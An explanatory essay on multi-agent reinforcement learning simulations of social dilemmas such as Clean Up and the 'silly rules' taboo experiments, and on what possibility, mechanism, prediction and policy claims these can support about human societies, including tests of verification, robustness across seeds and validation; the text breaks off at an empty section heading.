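# When Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Results License Claims about Real Societies

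## What are these simulations, and what claims are drawn from them?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn at once in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward. It is best known for its successes in competitive games such as StarCraft, but since about 2017 some researchers, many at Google DeepMind, have also used it to do social science. They build a small artificial world with something to share or fight over, let a population of agents learn to live there, and study the society that results. Agents have learned to fight over food, to punish, to trade and to take turns at work that earns them nothing directly. Researchers draw conclusions from these results about human groups, and sometimes about future populations of AI systems. How well a simulation supports such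 a conclusion depends on the exact claim and on which checks the simulation has passed.

### The Clean Up game

Much of this literature uses a game called Clean Up, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five players move around a small grid map with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. Players earn points only by collecting apples, which are worth one point each. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each time step, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop regrowing past the 40% mark. Each player has one beam that removes waste and another that fines a fellow player, taking 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The river is full of waste at the start of each episode, so players can't collect any apples until someone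 removes some of it.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, trained agents on a version with a slightly lower threshold, and they give the growth rule exactly. If $F_t$ is the fraction of the river under waste at time $t$, then below the threshold

$$\Pr(\text{apple regrows at } t) = 0.03 \times \frac{0.32 - F_t}{0.32}.$$

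The probability of growth is 0.03 when the river is clean, half that when 16% of the river is covered, and zero at 32%. Going to the river takes time that a player could have spent eating. If the others clean, a player does best by staying in the orchard, but if all five stay there, the orchard is soon bare.

### How the agents learn

Formally, Clean Up is a partially observable Markov game. Each state in its set of states $\mathcal{S}$ specifies where every player, apple and patch of waste is. An observation function $O(s,i)$ determines how much of state $s$ player $i$ can see, which in the 2018 version is a window of 15 by 15 squares. Each player has a set $\mathcal{A}^i$ of eight to ten actions for moving, turning and firing beams. A transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and every player's actions. A reward function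 $r^i$ gives each player an individual reward.

An agent's policy, $\pi^i(a \mid o)$, is its learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes: it assigns a probability to each action $a$ given observation $o$. The agent tries to find a policy with a high discounted return,

$$V^i_{\vec{\pi}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \gamma^3 r^i_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r^i_t$ is the agent's reward at time step $t$. This is the reward it can expect from the start of the game onward, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less. At 0.99, the value McKee and colleagues used, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than a hundredth. Since eating pays at once and cleaning pays late, a researcher who picks $\gamma$ is already leaning on the result. The arrow over $\pi$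 matters too. It stands for the policies of all the players together, so the best policy for one agent shifts whenever another agent learns something.

McKee and colleagues trained a population of 120 agents for each experimental condition, and their procedure is a good specimen of the training loop:

1. The program draws five agents at random from the population and puts them into one of 2,000 copies of the game running in parallel.
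2. At each time step an agent's neural network takes in the pixels of its local view, together with a running record of how much the players have cleaned. It puts out a probability for each action and an estimate of the discounted reward still to come. The agent draws its action from those probabilities.
3. The simulator applies all five actions, moves the world to its next state and pays the rewards.
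4. After 1,000 steps the episode ends, and the record of what each agent saw, did and earned goes to a separate process that holds that agent's network.
5. That process adjusts the network's weights $\theta^i$ by $\Delta\theta^i = \delta\,\gamma^t\,(G^i_t - V^i(s_t))\,\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a_t \mid s_t)$. Here $G^i_t$ is the return the agent actually got from time $t$ on, $V^i(s_t)$ is what its network had expected, and $\delta$ is the learning rate. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more probable, and one that turned out worse becomes less so.
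6. The cycle repeats until each agent has 100 million steps of experience, or about 100,000 episodes.

Each agent has its own network, which starts out random. Nobody tells the agents how to reach an apple, so at first they wander. Each learns only from its own experience, an arrangement called independent learning. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) explains that each agent therefore treats the others as part of the environment and never reasons about the fact that they are learning too. The paper calls this a kind of bounded rationality. It makes computation easier, but it is also an assumption about behaviour that a reader should weigh like any other.

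### What a sequential social dilemma adds

A social dilemma is a situation in which individual and collective interest pull apart. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Write $R$ for the payoff to each when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for the temptation payoff to a lone defector and $S$ for the sucker's payoff to the partner. Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when

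$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and when either $T > R$ (greed: exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one) or $P > S$ (fear: defecting together beats being exploited). Their Prisoner's Dilemma has $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, and it satisfies every one of these, greed and fear included.

A payoff matrix of this sort treats cooperation as a single choice. Real dilemmas unfold over time, people cooperate to different degrees, and each player can partly see what the other has begun to do and adjust to it. In Clean Up, for example, a step toward the river might begin a cleaning trip or a detour, so only the whole sequence of actions can be called cooperative. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. The researcher picks a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, plays them against each other, and enters the long-run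 payoffs in a matrix. If the inequalities hold for some starting states, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The matrix leaves out some features of the game that affect behaviour. Leibo and colleagues built two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, that both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the same change has opposite effects in them.

Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so this definition implicitly requires someone to judge how much aggression, or how little cleaning, makes a policy a defecting one.

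Hughes and colleagues (2018) restated the conditions for larger groups. In slightly simplified notation, let $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ be the payoff to a player who cooperates or defects while $k$ of the other $N-1$ players cooperate. The game is a dilemma if $C(N-1) > D(0)$ and $C(N-1) > C(0)$, and if $D(k) > C(k)$ when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed). The rules of Clean Up don't specify these payoffs, so the team measured them. They disabled the cleaning beam of some agents, so that those agents could only free ride, and gave the rest a small share in the group's reward to encourage them to clean. Then they plotted both payoffs against the number of cooperators in a Schelling diagram. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the same diagrams to check that the dilemmas are present in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine such games that includes a rebuilt Clean Up.

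Agents that care only about their own apples do badly at Clean Up. To get cooperation, researchers add a term to the reward. Hughes and colleagues borrowed theirs from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is player $i$'s own payoff. $B_i$ is the sum of the gaps between $i$ and every player who earned more, divided by the number of other players, $N-1$. $A_i$ is the same quantity for the players who earned less. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind others (roughly, envy) and the $\beta$ term for being ahead (roughly, guilt). In Clean Up, both gaps are based on running averages of recent reward instead of one-off payoffs. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to do most of the cleaning, and the group's total return was large. Envy did not help in this game.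 An agent that eats while others clean can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because that grows apples for the rest, whereas envy mostly gives it a reason to fine others.

### Other ways to simulate a society

A MARL simulation is a kind of agent-based model, a simulation in which a society's overall pattern arises from rules that individual agents follow. Agent-based modelling is older than deep learning. Modellers have usually written the agents' rules by hand and kept them simple, as *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) recounts, though some models of financial markets have long used learning agents. Modellers who write a rule by hand assume that people follow something like it and will keep following it when circumstances change.

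*Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models* (Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of modelling agents' behaviour for analysts who want to advise governments. The first is to fit behaviour to past data by regression, which assumes that old patterns will persist and that the data capture causes and not only correlations. The second is to write down a psychological model of decision-making, but many such models may fit the same observed choices. The third is reinforcement learning, where the modeller specifies what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it values, and training produces the behaviour. The paper favours reinforcement learning and argues that learned policies can represent real decisions, provided that the modeller knows what real people value and can write it down as a reward. It also warns that small changes to the behaviour model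 can produce a qualitatively different large-scale outcome, which applies equally to learned models.

In a newer style of simulation, a large language model plays each person. The researcher describes the person and the situation in words and treats the model's reply as that person's choice. Instead of specifying a reward, the researcher assumes that a model trained on human writing will act as people of that description would in that situation.

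### The case for learned behaviour

*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why researchers train agents from pixels. It studies social-ecological systems, such as fisheries and irrigation schemes, where people change an environment that in turn changes what they can do. Field studies of long-lasting fisheries show that their rules mostly govern where, when and how people fish, and much less how much they catch. A game in which players choose between two options, or name a sum to contribute, cannot represent rules about where or when to fish.

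Hertz and colleagues describe three ways a group might keep the river clean in Clean Up. Everyone can eat until the apples run out and then go to clean together, which is equal but wasteful. A few players can do most of the cleaning while the others eat, which saves travel but is unfair. Or the players can stagger their shifts, which is equal and fairly efficient. Clean Up distinguishes these arrangements, while a matrix game would represent all three as some amount of "cooperate".

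Their other argument is about learning. In a trained population, learning one skill makes it possible to learn the next, and the modeller need not foresee the sequence. In one simulated economy that they review, agents first learned to farm fruit for themselves, then to barter what they farmed well for what they preferred to eat. Once others were trading, some agents gave up farming and lived off price differences between places. Agents also have limited views and memories, as people do, which shape what a group can learn. Hertz and colleagues connect this to a distinction drawn by the statistician L. J. Savage. In small worlds, which classical game theory suits, one can plan everything in advance, while in large worlds one has to explore.

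This argument supports the environments better than it supports the agents, and Hertz and colleagues give some of the reasons themselves. A network that starts from random weights and learns slowly is very unlike a person, who has a lifetime of experience and can infer the rules of a game in minutes. People also cooperate far more when they can talk, and when Hertz and colleagues wrote, no MARL model had explained why. The phrase "learned, not scripted" also needs qualifying. Agents in Clean Up cooperate because someone chose a reward term that would make them do so. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that this choice is often made with prior knowledge of what would solve the task. Terms that work include guilt, a taste for matching others' kindness, a taste for influencing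 others and a concern for reputation. The cooperation itself is therefore closer to an input than a discovery. But the modeller does not specify what form it takes, such as turn-taking or territories, so that form is a discovery about the simulation.

### How agents should learn, and how they do

Researchers train multiple agents for different purposes, which are easy to confuse. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained of this confusion in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* and separated five agendas. The most relevant distinction here is between prescriptive and descriptive work. Prescriptive work studies how agents should learn. For example, an engineer with a fleet of robots wants the algorithm that performs best, whether or not any animal learns that way. Descriptive work, as Shoham and colleagues define it, studies how natural agents such as people learn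 in each other's presence. They insist that researchers doing descriptive work strongly justify their learning rule, for instance with laboratory experiments.

Leibo and colleagues also call their work descriptive, but they ask what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule. One can answer that by running the program, and the answer applies to people only if they learn in something like the same way. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024), which follows a later classification by Albrecht and colleagues, returns to the stronger sense of "descriptive", in which the aim is to simulate the actual behaviour of humans or animals. Much overclaiming probably starts when people take a result about what a learning rule produces as a description of how humans or animals actually behave.

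Some evidence links these algorithms to how animals and people learn. Leibo and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have found signals in the brain that resemble the algorithms' prediction errors, and that reinforcement learning is a candidate theory of how animals form habits. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reports that surprisingly simple models with no foresight can predict how people learn in some multi-player settings. But those models are very different from a deep network that learns from pixels over 100,000 episodes.

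An example from Shoham and colleagues shows what independent learning may leave out. One player chooses Up or Down, and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always gives the first player a higher immediate reward (2 against 1 if the partner plays Left, 4 against 3 if the partner plays Right). But a partner who notices that the first player keeps choosing Down will settle on Left, and the first player then gets 2 a round. By consistently playing Up, the first player can teach the partner to play Right, and get 3 a round. People do this deliberately, but an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment has no concept of teaching and would have to discover the strategy by chance.

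### Four kinds of claim

A researcher may use the agents' behavior in a simulation to make four kinds of claims about a target, meaning the real system of interest. Clean Up can illustrate each kind.

1. A *possibility claim* asserts that certain conditions can produce an outcome, and leaves open whether they do so anywhere real. Example: "Five learners who dislike being ahead of one another can keep the river clean without relying on fines."
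2. A *mechanism claim* asserts that a particular process produces the outcome in the target. Example: "People who share a river keep it clean because they dislike being seen to do less than their neighbours."
3. A *prediction claim* gives the direction or size of something that nobody has yet observed in the target. Example: "Farmers on this canal will clean it less next year, when they can no longer see who has done the work."
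4. A *policy claim* asserts that a given intervention would have a given effect. Example: "A public board listing each household's hours of cleaning would raise the hours worked on the canal."

The wording of published claims often fits more than one of these kinds. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues wrote that their results "help explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist", which could be a possibility claim or a mechanism claim about humanity. Hughes and colleagues are more careful in the 2025 paper. They describe two regularities in how people play Clean Up and show that agents with a concern for reputation reproduce both, but they explicitly do not claim that reputation drives people's behaviour, since another model might fit equally well. Hertz and colleagues anticipate rich simulations that could help plan interventions in real communities. Using simulations this way would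 involve policy claims, which would need much stronger evidence.

### Three tests for a claim about a target

A claim that reaches beyond the simulation is justified only if the program works as described, the result does not depend on incidental choices, and the model resembles its target in the ways that matter for the claim.

Modellers call the check on the program *verification*, and the published rules of Clean Up show why it matters. In the main text of the 2018 paper, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up. The appendix gives the growth probability as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the river's saturation with waste. Read literally, that makes apples grow faster in a dirtier river. The slip is almost certainly in the write-up and not in the program, because the agents learned to clean and profited from it. But a team that rebuilt the game from the appendix alone would build one with no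 dilemma. McKee and colleagues' paper has a smaller discrepancy. In the main text, a fine takes 4 points from the giver and 40 from the receiver, while the supplement lists 1 and 50 for the trained agents.

The incidental choices are seeds and learning settings. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, so two runs that differ only in seed differ only by chance. Learning settings, or hyperparameters, are values the researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate, the discount factor or the size of the network. Neither corresponds to anything the researcher wants to claim about a fishery. The population an agent happens to train with can matter just as much. Osoba and colleagues trained one agent in a game where 301 players each pick one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. The other 300 followed simple fixed procedures, and the winning side repeated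 in a regular cycle. The agent learned to pick correctly every time. It often failed against a newly drawn population with the same kind of procedures, because it had learned the first population's cycle rather than the game.

*Validation* is the check that the model resembles the target in the respects the claim depends on. The term can mislead because it is also used for checks on the game itself. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2018 of "validating the environments", meaning that they used Schelling diagrams to show that their games were social dilemmas. This establishes a property of the games but nothing about any group of people. Researchers published several papers on Clean Up, one of these games, before anyone compared the agents with people playing it.

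Which similarities between the agents and the farmers matter depends on the claim. To predict that farmers will clean less when nobody can see them, a researcher needs agents that respond to being watched roughly as farmers do, but it doesn't matter that the agents have no metabolism and never tire. To claim that reputation is the cause, the researcher also needs observations that would have come out differently if the cause were guilt or habit. Recommending the public board requires reason to think that the farmers would keep behaving as modelled once the board was up.

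## What can a simulation show without data from a real society?

Many papers about trained agents contain no observations of people, and readers have to notice the resemblance to human life for themselves. Modellers defended this approach well before anyone trained agents with deep networks. Their defence is serious, but it justifies less than many of them would like.

### Growing a pattern

The best-known version comes from Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. To explain a large-scale pattern such as a norm or a distribution of wealth, he argues, one has to say how individuals could have produced it while acting on local information and without central control. The modeller writes rules for individuals, puts a population of them in a suitable environment, and sees whether the pattern appears. If it does, the rules have *generative sufficiency*: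 they are enough to produce the pattern. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence", or in symbols

$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \supset \neg Ex),$$

where $Gx$ means that someone has grown pattern $x$ in a model and $Ex$ that someone has explained how it emerged.

This is in one way a stricter standard than economists usually apply. An economist may account for a pattern by proving that it is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. Epstein grants that such a proof may explain why the pattern persists, but it doesn't show how a society would reach the equilibrium, or whether it could do so in a reasonable time. MARL does well by this standard because a researcher can replay every step from the agents' first random moves to whatever norm they end up with.

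Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, adds that every run of such a model is a deduction. The program applies fixed rules to a fixed starting state, and even its random draws follow mechanically from the seed. A run therefore proves, without any data, that these rules lead to this outcome from this starting state and seed. But a deduction explains something in the world only if its premises are acceptable, and in MARL the premises include a reward function, a learning rule and a population of untrained agents with no experienced ones to learn from.

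### One pattern, many mechanisms

Epstein rejects the converse of his motto, that growing a pattern in a simulation is enough to explain it. Growing the pattern is necessary, but it only makes the rules a candidate explanation. He worked on a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until about 1300, and he imagines a version whose agents reach the historical settlement pattern by stumbling around backward and blindfolded. Nobody would accept that behavior as an explanation. His other example is Barnsley's fern, a short mathematical procedure that draws a convincing black spleenwort. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, and eventually a piece of root, which is not how a real fern grows.

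Different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, a problem called *equifinality*, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which one produced it. Epstein's remedy is to study individuals, perhaps in a psychology laboratory, to find out which rules people follow. He didn't consider the problem urgent. In 1999 he called a surplus of rival explanations "an embarrassment of riches", and in 2005 he said he found it hard to devise even one set of rules that worked.

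Finding agents that generate a given social pattern is easier now. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a method in which the modeller starts from the pattern and a program evolves agents that generate it. Reinforcement learning automates part of the same search and readily produces rival explanations. Several different reward terms get agents to cooperate in the game Clean Up, so the success of any one of them is weak evidence that the corresponding motive explains why people cooperate.

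### What an unrealistic model can teach

Philosophers of economics have argued about the same problem using much simpler models. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, examines two famous ones. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, the reader scatters two kinds of coin over a grid of 8 by 8 squares, leaving some empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square where it would meet that condition. Sharply segregated blocks form, although the rule does not require them.

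The other is George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the owner knows how good a car is. At any price $p$, only owners whose cars are worth $p$ or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer is worth $p/2$ to its owner. Buyers value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does, so the average car is worth only $\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot\tfrac{p}{2}=\tfrac{3}{4}p$ to them and they refuse to pay $p$. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold. Sugden points out that this conclusion is too strong, since people do buy used cars. He also points out that Akerlof offers no evidence that sellers of nearly new cars know much more than buyers.

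In Sugden's analysis, both authors implicitly make three claims: that a regularity $R$ occurs in the world, that certain factors $F$ operate there, and that $F$ causes $R$. They support the first two with anecdotes and use the model only for the third. Sugden thinks this is legitimate. The model describes an imaginary world, and the reader reasons by induction from that world to ours. The more credible it is that the imaginary world could have been real, the more confident the reader is in the inference. To be credible, the model must be internally consistent, and its assumptions "must also cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world" (Sugden, quoted in *Introduction on Modeling*, a University of Basel course text).

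On this account, a model without data of its own can lend some support to a mechanism claim. Critics doubt the induction, which Hoyningen-Huene calls "putative" in *Sugden on Economic Models*. Induction ordinarily goes from observed cases to unobserved cases of the same kind, and a sheet of paper covered in coins is not an observed city. The inference therefore depends on a judgement of similarity, which is easy to influence. In MARL, the researcher calls a coloured pixel a "berry" and a loss of points a "punishment", and these names can make a simulated world seem credible even when nothing in the code does.

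In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), Sugden compares his account with a more modest view, that modelling is "conceptual exploration" and contributes to explanatory theories only eventually. He allows that many modellers see their own work this way.

Another defence relies on *minimal* models, which, as some philosophers use the term, neither resemble the world nor obey its accepted regularities. One can still learn from such a model if it gives good reason to change one's confidence in a hypothesis about the world, mainly a claim that something is necessary or impossible. For example, someone who believes that sharp segregation requires a widespread desire for segregation has reason to doubt that after seeing Schelling's coins. But this works only if someone found the necessity claim plausible in the first place and the model describes a possibility worth taking seriously.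 The second condition brings back some of Sugden's demand for credibility. The model also cannot show how often the possibility occurs.

Simulations can produce many possibilities of this kind without explaining much. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) cite criticisms of research on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Northcott and Alexandrova observed that more than 16,000 articles on the game since 1960 had largely failed to explain the phenomena that social scientists care about. Arnold found practically no successful empirical application in thirty years of simulating the repeated game. He also criticised modellers who respond to challenges by calling their models exploratory without saying where the exploration ends.

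### The silly-rules experiments

A well-known MARL study by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a good test of these ideas. It was published in 2020 as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, and in 2022, with further analysis, as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They call a rule "silly" if people care about it and enforce it although breaking it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a rule about what colour to wear to a funeral. Obeying these rules and punishing violations both take effort, so a society would seem to do better with as few of them as possible.

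Their agents live on a grid of 33 by 12 squares, among berries of 24 colours. Berries are plentiful, so unlike in Clean Up nobody competes for food. Each is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous: 100 steps after an agent eats such a berry, every further berry is worth only 1 point to it. By then the agent has eaten many other things, and it has great trouble learning which one did the harm. Agents can also fire a beam that costs the user 20 points and the target 35. Each population lives under one of three conditions:

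- **No rules.** No berry is taboo, and firing the beam always loses points.
- **Important rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see its own mark. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, which leaves a profit of 15 after the cost of firing. The hit also removes the mark.
- **Silly rule.** The poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry, on identical terms.

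Every punishment lowers the group's total score, by 20 points if the punished agent is marked and by 55 if it is not. Poisoning reduces an agent's score by 3 points per berry, so a correct punishment makes up for the 20 points lost only if it prevents that reduction on about seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry does not directly prevent any poisoning.

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two conditions with taboos and five under no rules. Each population had 12 learners, and the program drew eight of them for each episode of 1,000 steps. They ran their statistical tests across populations because agents that train together influence one another's behaviour and so are not independent observations.

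With no rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of taboos, they did. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only after that began to leave the taboo berries alone. The second taboo produced more offenders early in training, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offender ate, whereas obeying a rule requires learning to recognise a particular berry. According to Köster and colleagues, the silly rule therefore helps because practice on harmless offences makes the group better at enforcing the rule that matters.

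The effect on the group's total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared the two taboo conditions in each. The populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in three periods in the middle of training: the fourth, the fifth and the sixth. The $p$-values rose from 0.0005 in the first of these to 0.003 and then 0.022. Only the differences in the fourth and fifth remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. Those populations continued to avoid poison better, but later in training this no longer gave them significantly more total reward.

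To check the explanation, the team took agents out of their populations at various stages and put each alone in an empty room with one object and with its learning switched off. Agents from the silly-rule condition were quicker to punish a marked player and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. When the important rule was the only rule, populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later ($r=-0.79$), but in the silly-rule condition this correlation was weaker and not significant ($r=-0.39$, $p=0.15$), perhaps because those populations all punished a lot, which left little variation to correlate. The evidence that practice is the cause therefore comes mostly from the comparison between conditions.

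In the 2020 paper, Köster and colleagues also varied the environment. They expected the silly rule to help more in larger groups, where offenders are closer at hand, and in harder learning problems, with more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison acts. All three changes affected the size of the benefit, but none raised or lowered it steadily. Among groups of six to ten players, for example, the benefit peaked at eight, the number in the standard set-up. Delays of 50 to 150 steps gave a similarly uneven pattern. Part of the unevenness may come from the measurement, because the team compared every setting over the same middle stretch of training. They had picked that stretch because the benefit appeared there in the standard set-up, but a population that learns faster or slower could have its best period outside it. These results don't support a general rule such as "silly rules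 help more in larger groups".

### What follows about human taboos

The experiments show that a rule with no direct benefit and some drawbacks need not leave a group worse off, since it didn't do so for these simulated learners, at least for a while. Anyone who maintains that arbitrary rules can only harm human groups now needs a further argument, for instance that people don't need practice at punishing. We can learn this kind of lesson from a minimal model, without data about people.

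The experiments do not show why human taboos exist. By Epstein's motto, a simulation must grow a phenomenon to explain how it emerged, but the researchers built the taboo into this one. They decided which berries were forbidden, the environment marked the offenders, and the reward function gave 15 points for each correct punishment. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they "supplied our agents with an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, and that the higher payoffs alone are no basis for concluding that silly rules evolved for this reason. They add that supporting that conclusion would require showing that the benefit to the group outweighs the advantage of individuals who take no part.

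Descriptions of the result have been less consistent. In a manuscript from April 2021, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the results "demonstrate a new account" of why such rules are so common, while in the published paper they "suggest an account". In a January 2022 post on DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues say the study addresses the open question of "how to explain the existence" of arbitrary norms, and they look ahead to testing interventions such as tax codes in more realistic simulations. A reader who starts with the post could easily mistake a possibility claim for a mechanism claim.

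*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), which shares two researchers with the previous model, describes a rival mechanism. Its agents have nothing to practise because they know every rule from the start, and each is by nature either a punisher or not. They don't know how many of the others are punishers, and so whether staying in the group is worth the risk. Every interaction gives them a little evidence, and interactions under a silly rule do so without putting anything important at stake. In simulated groups of 100, those with many silly rules that reduced payoffs only slightly kept more of their members after a false alarm about enforcement, and broke up sooner when enforcement really had collapsed. When signalling a willingness to punish reduced punishers' payoffs more, groups with a high density of silly rules failed quickly. Pointless rules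 can be useful to a group in both models, through practice in one and information in the other, so observing that a society has such rules and does well is not enough to choose between them.

### From a possible mechanism to a plausible one

Philosophers distinguish *how-possibly* explanations, which describe how something could have come about, from *how-actually* explanations, which describe how it did. Zhao and colleagues turn this distinction into a scale. They had simulations with language models in mind, but nothing in the scale depends on that. They describe a model as $M=(S,T,I,E)$, and each level adds one component:

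| Level | Component added | What the model can offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $S$, a working simulation | a sandbox |
| 1 | $T$, a target phenomenon, defined so that one can tell whether it has occurred | a demonstration that the pattern can arise |
| 2 | $I$, a hypothesis and a mapping from parts of the program to parts of the world | a how-possibly explanation |
| 3 | $E$, evidence that bears on the hypothesis and could count against it | a plausible mechanism, if the evidence holds up |

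The silly-rules study has a problem with $T$. If the target is the abundance of pointless rules in human societies, the simulation doesn't generate it. The target could instead be that groups with an extra pointless rule learn their important rules sooner. The simulation does generate that, but neither of the two papers presents measurements showing that it happens among people. Someone would have to show that it does before the simulated mechanism could explain it.

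The study does better at $I$. Köster and colleagues suggest that the beam stands for anything that penalizes an offender, even mockery or a raised eyebrow, and that the bonus stands for whatever makes people want to punish. The mapping is weakest at the model's most artificial feature, which is that all 12 agents begin as novices and the group has to discover enforcement from nothing. A human child joins adults who already know how to enforce the rules. The order of learning may also differ. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* holds that children's early enforcement builds on early compliance, whereas the simulated agents had to become good at enforcement before they learned to comply.

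The scale sets too low a bar for $E$. Zhao and colleagues accept experiments on the simulation itself as evidence, such as removing a component to see whether the pattern disappears. These experiments can show what drives the simulation, but their results would be the same whether or not people worked that way. By that standard, varying the number of berries would count as evidence for a claim about human taboos. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their top level needs finer distinctions between kinds of evidence.

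Evidence for a mechanism claim has to come from people, and it must be able to contradict the hypothesis. One testable link is whether skill at enforcing one norm carries over to another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes an experiment on a related question, whether people who watch others punish certain violations extract a general rule and apply it to new ones. A sharper test would compare the predictions of the two silly-rules models. In a long-established group whose members already punish competently, extra practice should help little, so the hypothesis of Köster and colleagues predicts almost no benefit from a pointless rule. The information hypothesis predicts that the rule would still help whenever members had reason to wonder whether others would keep enforcing the rules that matter.

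## Would the result survive other seeds and other learning settings?

Comparing trained agents with people is worthwhile only if the agents' behaviour is stable across seeds and learning settings. A new seed changes the networks' starting weights and the simulated world's random events, so a population that learned to share under one seed may learn to fight under another. Different learning settings can have the same effect. The problem with seeds is mostly statistical, but the problem with settings is harder because we have to decide how much of the program counts as an assumption about people.

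### One trained population is one observation

Agents that train together shape one another's behaviour. If a few happen to start punishing, the rest learn to live among punishers, and a researcher who counts every agent as separate evidence that punishment emerges is counting the same chance event many times. The 120 agents that McKee and colleagues trained together on Clean Up are in this sense a single observation of what the training produces. Köster and colleagues compared whole populations in their tests for this reason.

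The size of the error depends on how alike the agents in a population become. Take $n$ populations of $m$ agents each, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between agents, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two agents from the same population. The variance of the overall average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With five populations of 12 agents and $\rho = 0.5$, the bracket equals 6.5, so the 60 agents provide about as much information as nine independent ones. With $\rho = 1$, they provide as much as five. Extra test episodes don't help either, because a thousand episodes with one trained population measure its behavior very precisely but don't show how another trained population would behave.

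Suppose that a researcher trains $n$ populations and all of them cooperate. If a share $p$ of all possible seeds leads to cooperation, the chance of this clean sweep is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Populations trained, all cooperating | Lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
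| 5 | 55% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a world in which almost half of all seeds end some other way.

How many runs a study needs depends on its claim. For a possibility claim, one run is enough, provided that the program works as described. Mechanism and prediction claims depend on what usually happens, and five runs are weak evidence of that. Even a precise figure for how often runs cooperate would describe only the program. The seed draws starting weights from a distribution that a programmer chose, and no human group begins from such a draw, so cooperation in 90% of runs does not mean that 90% of villages would cooperate.

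Comparisons between conditions need even more care. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm, with five seeds each, on the task of controlling a simulated running robot. A standard significance test found a difference between the two sets ($p = 0.031$). A test at the 5% level should find a nonexistent difference 5% of the time, but one common test did so about 10% of the time when they repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm into random groups of five. Tests on small samples also miss real differences. In another of their comparisons, five seeds per side gave a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they had observed, and ten seeds reduced that to 19%. These experiments used single agents, and results from populations are probably noisier because one agent's luck changes what all the others learn.

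### When runs settle into different equilibria

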